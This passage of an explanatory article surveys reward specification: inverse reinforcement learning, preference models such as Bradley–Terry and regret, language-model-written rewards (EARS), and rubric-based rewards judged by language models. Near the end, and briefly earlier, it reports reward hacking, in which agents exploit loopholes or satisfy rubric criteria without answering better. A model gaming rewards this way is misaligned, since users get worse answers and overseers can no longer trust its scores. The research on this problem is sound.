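Here $R$ lists the reward of every state, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The expression $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of every state under the owner's policy. The condition therefore requires the average value of the next state to be at least as high under the owner's action as under any other action.

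A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every state then has a value of 0. So does any other constant reward, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. The program can easily exclude constant rewards, but many sensible-looking rewards meet the condition too. Suppose the owner always takes the long corridor, which adds three minutes but avoids a 1.5% risk of a bump. Any bump cost above 200 minutes explains this choice. With a cost of 201 or 10,000, the robot will take the same corridor as the owner. But the two costs lead to different behavior at a shortcut that saves five minutes at a 1% risk, which is worth taking only if a bump costs less than 500 minutes.

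To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell suggest two rules of thumb. The reward should make the demonstrated policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin, and its numbers should be small. If a minute costs 1 and a bump costs $c$, the program picks the $c$ that maximises

$$(0.015\,c - 3) - \lambda c$$

The brackets contain the margin between the two corridors, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the program penalizes large numbers. The program returns the largest cost the designer allows if $\lambda$ is below 0.015, and 200, the smallest cost that fits, if it is above. The owner's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the designer has effectively set the cost of a bump by choosing $\lambda$ and an upper limit.

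More varied demonstrations narrow the range. If an owner refuses the three-minute shortcut but accepts the five-minute one, the penalty for a bump must be between 200 and 500. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant.

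Cao and colleagues' proof applies to people who choose partly at random, with better actions more likely. Every method of this kind must assume something about how a person's wishes lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioural model and argue that no realistic one will ever be entirely right. Most programs assume that people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists and economists have found that both assumptions are often wrong. If an anxious owner makes long detours because they dislike uncertainty, a program that assumes risk neutrality will infer a higher cost for bumps than the owner would give them.

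Learning the behavioural model from the same demonstrations doesn't solve this. A person who always takes the best action under a reward $r$ behaves exactly like one who always takes the worst action under $-r$, so we can't distinguish them from behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that degenerate solutions always exist when a program learns the reward and the behavioural model together with a bias toward simple explanations.

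The ambiguity matters less if the robot only has to do as well as the owner. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert, here the owner, maximises a weighted sum of known features. If the robot's average totals for minutes, bumps and battery charge match the owner's, its score matches too, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng prove that their program comes close to the expert's performance even though it may never find the expert's reward. But somebody has to list the features first, and if driving over the rug isn't on the list, the robot can match every total while still doing it.

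### Learning from comparisons

People can often judge a performance that they couldn't give themselves. The Gradient gives the example of a simulated figure learning to run. Almost anyone can see whether it is running properly, but hardly anyone could work out the commands for its joints. Many programs therefore learn a reward from people's choices between two trajectories, or between short segments of them. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$:

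$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

$G$ is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Suppose a minute costs 1, trip $A$ takes four minutes and trip $B$ takes six, with no other differences. The returns are −4 and −6, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

The model predicts that the owner will choose the quicker trip 88% of the time. This rises to 99% if the difference is five minutes and falls to 50% if there is no difference. The program searches for the reward function that makes people's recorded choices most probable.

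In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used this model to learn a reward from comparisons, trained an agent on that reward, then asked people to compare new segments of the agent's behaviour and repeated the cycle. Most later work on reinforcement learning from human feedback has kept the model. Developers of language models use it too, usually treating a whole response as a single step.

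The person no longer has to say how bad a bump is, but the program has to infer it from something, such as the person's choices between outcomes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that if people never make mistakes, these choices give only a ranking, which isn't enough to decide between gambles. In the paper's example, a safe action gives 0, and a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or to win. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who compares the three outcomes will put the win first, the safe result second and the loss last.

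The Bradley–Terry model infers how strongly people prefer one option from how inconsistently they choose it. If owners choose the six-minute trip 12% of the time, the two-minute difference gets a fairly small weight. The sizes of the learned rewards therefore depend on people making errors in the pattern the formula assumes. The model can't distinguish an owner who misses the difference because the video is blurry from one who hardly cares about it.

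Comparisons between segments of equal length also can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward. If each segment lasts ten steps, adding −1 to the reward at each step lowers both sums by 10 and adding +1 raises both by 10, so the difference stays the same. But in tasks that can end early, such a constant can change the best policy. Knox and colleagues found that the usual model did catastrophically badly on these tasks without a special correction. They suggest this may be one reason researchers often make every episode the same length.

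### Do people judge by the sum of the rewards?

Knox and colleagues' more basic objection is that the usual model leaves out where a segment starts and where it leads. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it hasn't received a penalty. Another car escapes a crash with only a scrape and gets a small penalty. The first car has the higher sum of rewards, but most people would probably prefer the second.

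They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. When chance plays no part, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V_*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V_*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V_*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. Suppose the robot is five steps from the desk, each step costs 1, and the trip ends at the desk. Two steps towards the desk leave it three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction leave it seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both segments have the same sum of rewards, −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each half the time. If regret replaces the sum in the formula, the model predicts that 98% will prefer the first.

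This is closely related to how experts who write rewards by hand confuse reward with value. A person who likes a segment because it ends near the desk is judging value. If a program treats that answer as a judgement of summed reward, it will learn to reward the robot for being near the desk, which may be why agents loiter one step short of a goal.

To test their idea, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned \$50, hitting a sheep lost \$50, and ordinary moves cost \$1 or \$2 depending on the road surface. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

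The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss on new data of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the person's actual choice. The improvement is modest, and much of what people chose remained unpredictable. More direct support for the idea comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people still tended to prefer the segment that led to a better position.

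The researchers also learned reward functions from subsets of the data. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to nearly optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to nearly optimal behaviour, although the regret model usually kept a slight advantage. The data for this comparison included extra segments that the researchers had chosen to help the summed-reward model. Without those segments, the summed-reward model did worse than a policy that moved at random.

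To calculate regret, the program has to know or estimate the best behaviour under each reward it considers, which the usual model doesn't require. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions. These participants had just learned the rules of a small grid, but someone comparing insulin doses might not know which was best.

*Influencing humans to conform to preference models for RLHF* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, addresses the mismatch by trying to bring the preferences people express closer to the model. The models agree when two trajectories start in the same state, both run to the end and involve no chance, because comparing their regret is then the same as comparing their returns. Asking about complete trips therefore avoids much of the problem, but complete trips can be long and tedious to compare.

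### Rewards written by language models

In 2023, Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward function as code. Systems of this kind train an agent on the code, observe the result and have the model revise the reward. This automates the trial and error that engineers do by hand. But someone still has to decide what counts as a better result, and each round requires more training.

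Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to avoid the repeated training, which can be slow or dangerous outside a simulator. Their 2026 method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), produces a reward in two stages without running an agent.

In the first, two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They start from a short description of the task and a list of what the agent can observe. They propose objectives, drop those the program can't measure, and write a small function to calculate each remaining one as a feature. For pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people who are critically ill, the strictness of the lockdown and hospital capacity. The model also guesses the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over a trajectory.

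In the second stage, the program generates trajectories by picking random feature totals within these ranges. It looks for pairs that differ in at most two features and whose order is most uncertain given the answers so far. For the delivery robot, a question might compare a six-minute trip with one bump to a 40-minute trip with none, at the same battery use. The program then fits a weight to each feature, and the final reward is the weighted sum of the features.

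Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulated pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. They used 500 trajectories to measure agreement with the true rewards by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 when two rewards rank all trajectories identically. For comparison, they asked the same language model, Gemini 3, to write the reward directly.

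No person labelled any of the preferences. In some tests, the labels came from the true reward. In the others, Gemini read a description of the objectives and answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted. The realistic descriptions imitate what a careful stakeholder might write, while the detailed ones give much more information about the true reward, often including its exact trade-offs. With Gemini's labels, the average agreement over three runs was as follows for five of the six rewards:

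| True reward | Realistic description, direct prompting | Realistic description, EARS | Detailed description, direct prompting | Detailed description, EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, second reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, first reward (health) | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, second reward (cost) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, first reward (speed, distance and smoothness) | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
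| Traffic, second reward (average speed) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The largest improvement was on the first glucose reward. If no trajectories tie, a score of 0.27 means the written reward orders about 64% of pairs correctly, and 0.85 means about 93%. On the first traffic reward, EARS with the realistic description did no better than chance. The remaining reward, the first pandemic one, also penalises tightening the rules when infections are low. Direct prompting scored −0.37 with the realistic description and −0.14 with the detailed one. EARS reached 0.32 with the detailed description, but with the realistic one it doesn't seem to have beaten direct prompting.

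The traffic result may partly reflect an oddity in the true reward, which gives 0 for a collision but can give less than 0 for hard braking. A crash can therefore score better than the braking that would prevent it. The realistic description puts safety before everything else, so a method that followed it would differ from the true reward in such cases, and arguably should.

When the true reward supplied the labels, EARS scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and glucose rewards, from 2,000 noisy comparisons. The true reward can't score an invented trajectory directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the same trajectories they later used for the evaluation, which made the test somewhat favourable to EARS. The scores fell to between −0.42 and 0.44 when the program used the raw observations (312 in the pandemic simulator) instead of the features the model had designed.

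The language model did a useful part of the designer's work here, but the description still has to specify the trade-offs. One realistic description gives public health priority, but not absolute priority. In the true reward, an extra percentage point of the population in critical condition is as bad as the strictest lockdown. That figure can't be derived from the description, so Gemini had to fill in how much illness justifies a lockdown. A stakeholder who disagreed with that choice would have to spot it in the finished weights.

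People could answer the questions themselves. At 10 seconds each, 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons would take 2.8 to 5.6 hours. But some of the invented trajectories would be bizarre. The pandemic task sums the share of people who are critically ill over 192 steps, so if the model lets that share range from 0 to 1 at each step, the total can be anything from 0 to 192. A total of 96 means that half the population is critically ill at an average step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't know whether stakeholders could reason sensibly about such cases.

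They also didn't train any agents on the learned rewards. The 500 test trajectories came from agents learning from the true reward, so they probably include few of the loopholes that an agent trained on a faulty reward would look for. The results don't show how EARS compares with Eureka either, because the direct prompting had no rounds of revision.

### Rubrics as rewards

For many questions, no program can check whether a language model's answer is right. Developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria like the marking scheme for an exam. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the result becomes the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the formula is

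$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. This is the familiar weighted sum of features, except that each question has its own features and a language model measures them.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer for each. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers set each label's weight by hand.

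One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Applied to its rubric, these weights give:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends the safe dose in the reference answer | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 0.7 |
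| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the dose scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. An answer with the right dose that skips the step-by-step calculation and some of the patient's data scores 3.9/5.3 = 0.74. The answer with the wrong dose therefore earns more reward, although it is the one that could hurt someone. This is partly because three overlapping criteria for the calculation make up 45% of the total weight, while the dose makes up 19%.

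Rubrics did help in training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
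| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the last three rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark, so nobody had to set numerical weights. This worked better in the main experiments than the weighted sum, which the researchers say can be brittle. But how the criteria trade off against each other is then implicit in the judge, where a doctor can't inspect it. Expert knowledge also still seems to matter, since rubrics were better when the model that wrote them had a reference answer.

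The importance labels made little difference. In a separate test, training with them gave 37.2% and without them 38.8%. This fits the earlier finding that rough weights are often good enough, but an average over many conversations can hide a few in which the order of two answers matters a lot.

Later work tries to improve how the program combines the criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that answers that meet different criteria can earn the same total. They use a statistical model from educational testing that estimates an answer's quality from which criteria it meets and how well each criterion distinguishes between answers. Across four sets of tests, their method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard training method. But a criterion can distinguish between answers well without mattering much to the person who asked,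 so the method doesn't determine how important each criterion should be.

The judge can be small. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used one with 1.7 billion parameters to raise a model's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge with 8 billion parameters raised it only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long. These scores measure how well the model satisfied the rubrics' criteria, including any that were badly chosen.

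A model can learn to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers, just as it can learn to pass faulty programming tests. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as overfitting to brittle rubrics, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a different kind of rubric to reduce it. Researchers still need to check for overfitting when experts write the criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment with expert criteria for 402 prompts, in which the average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. To see whether the improvement depended on the judge, the researchers generated new answers and had a different model grade them. The result also suggested improvement but was inconclusive, partly because both the answers and the judge had changed.
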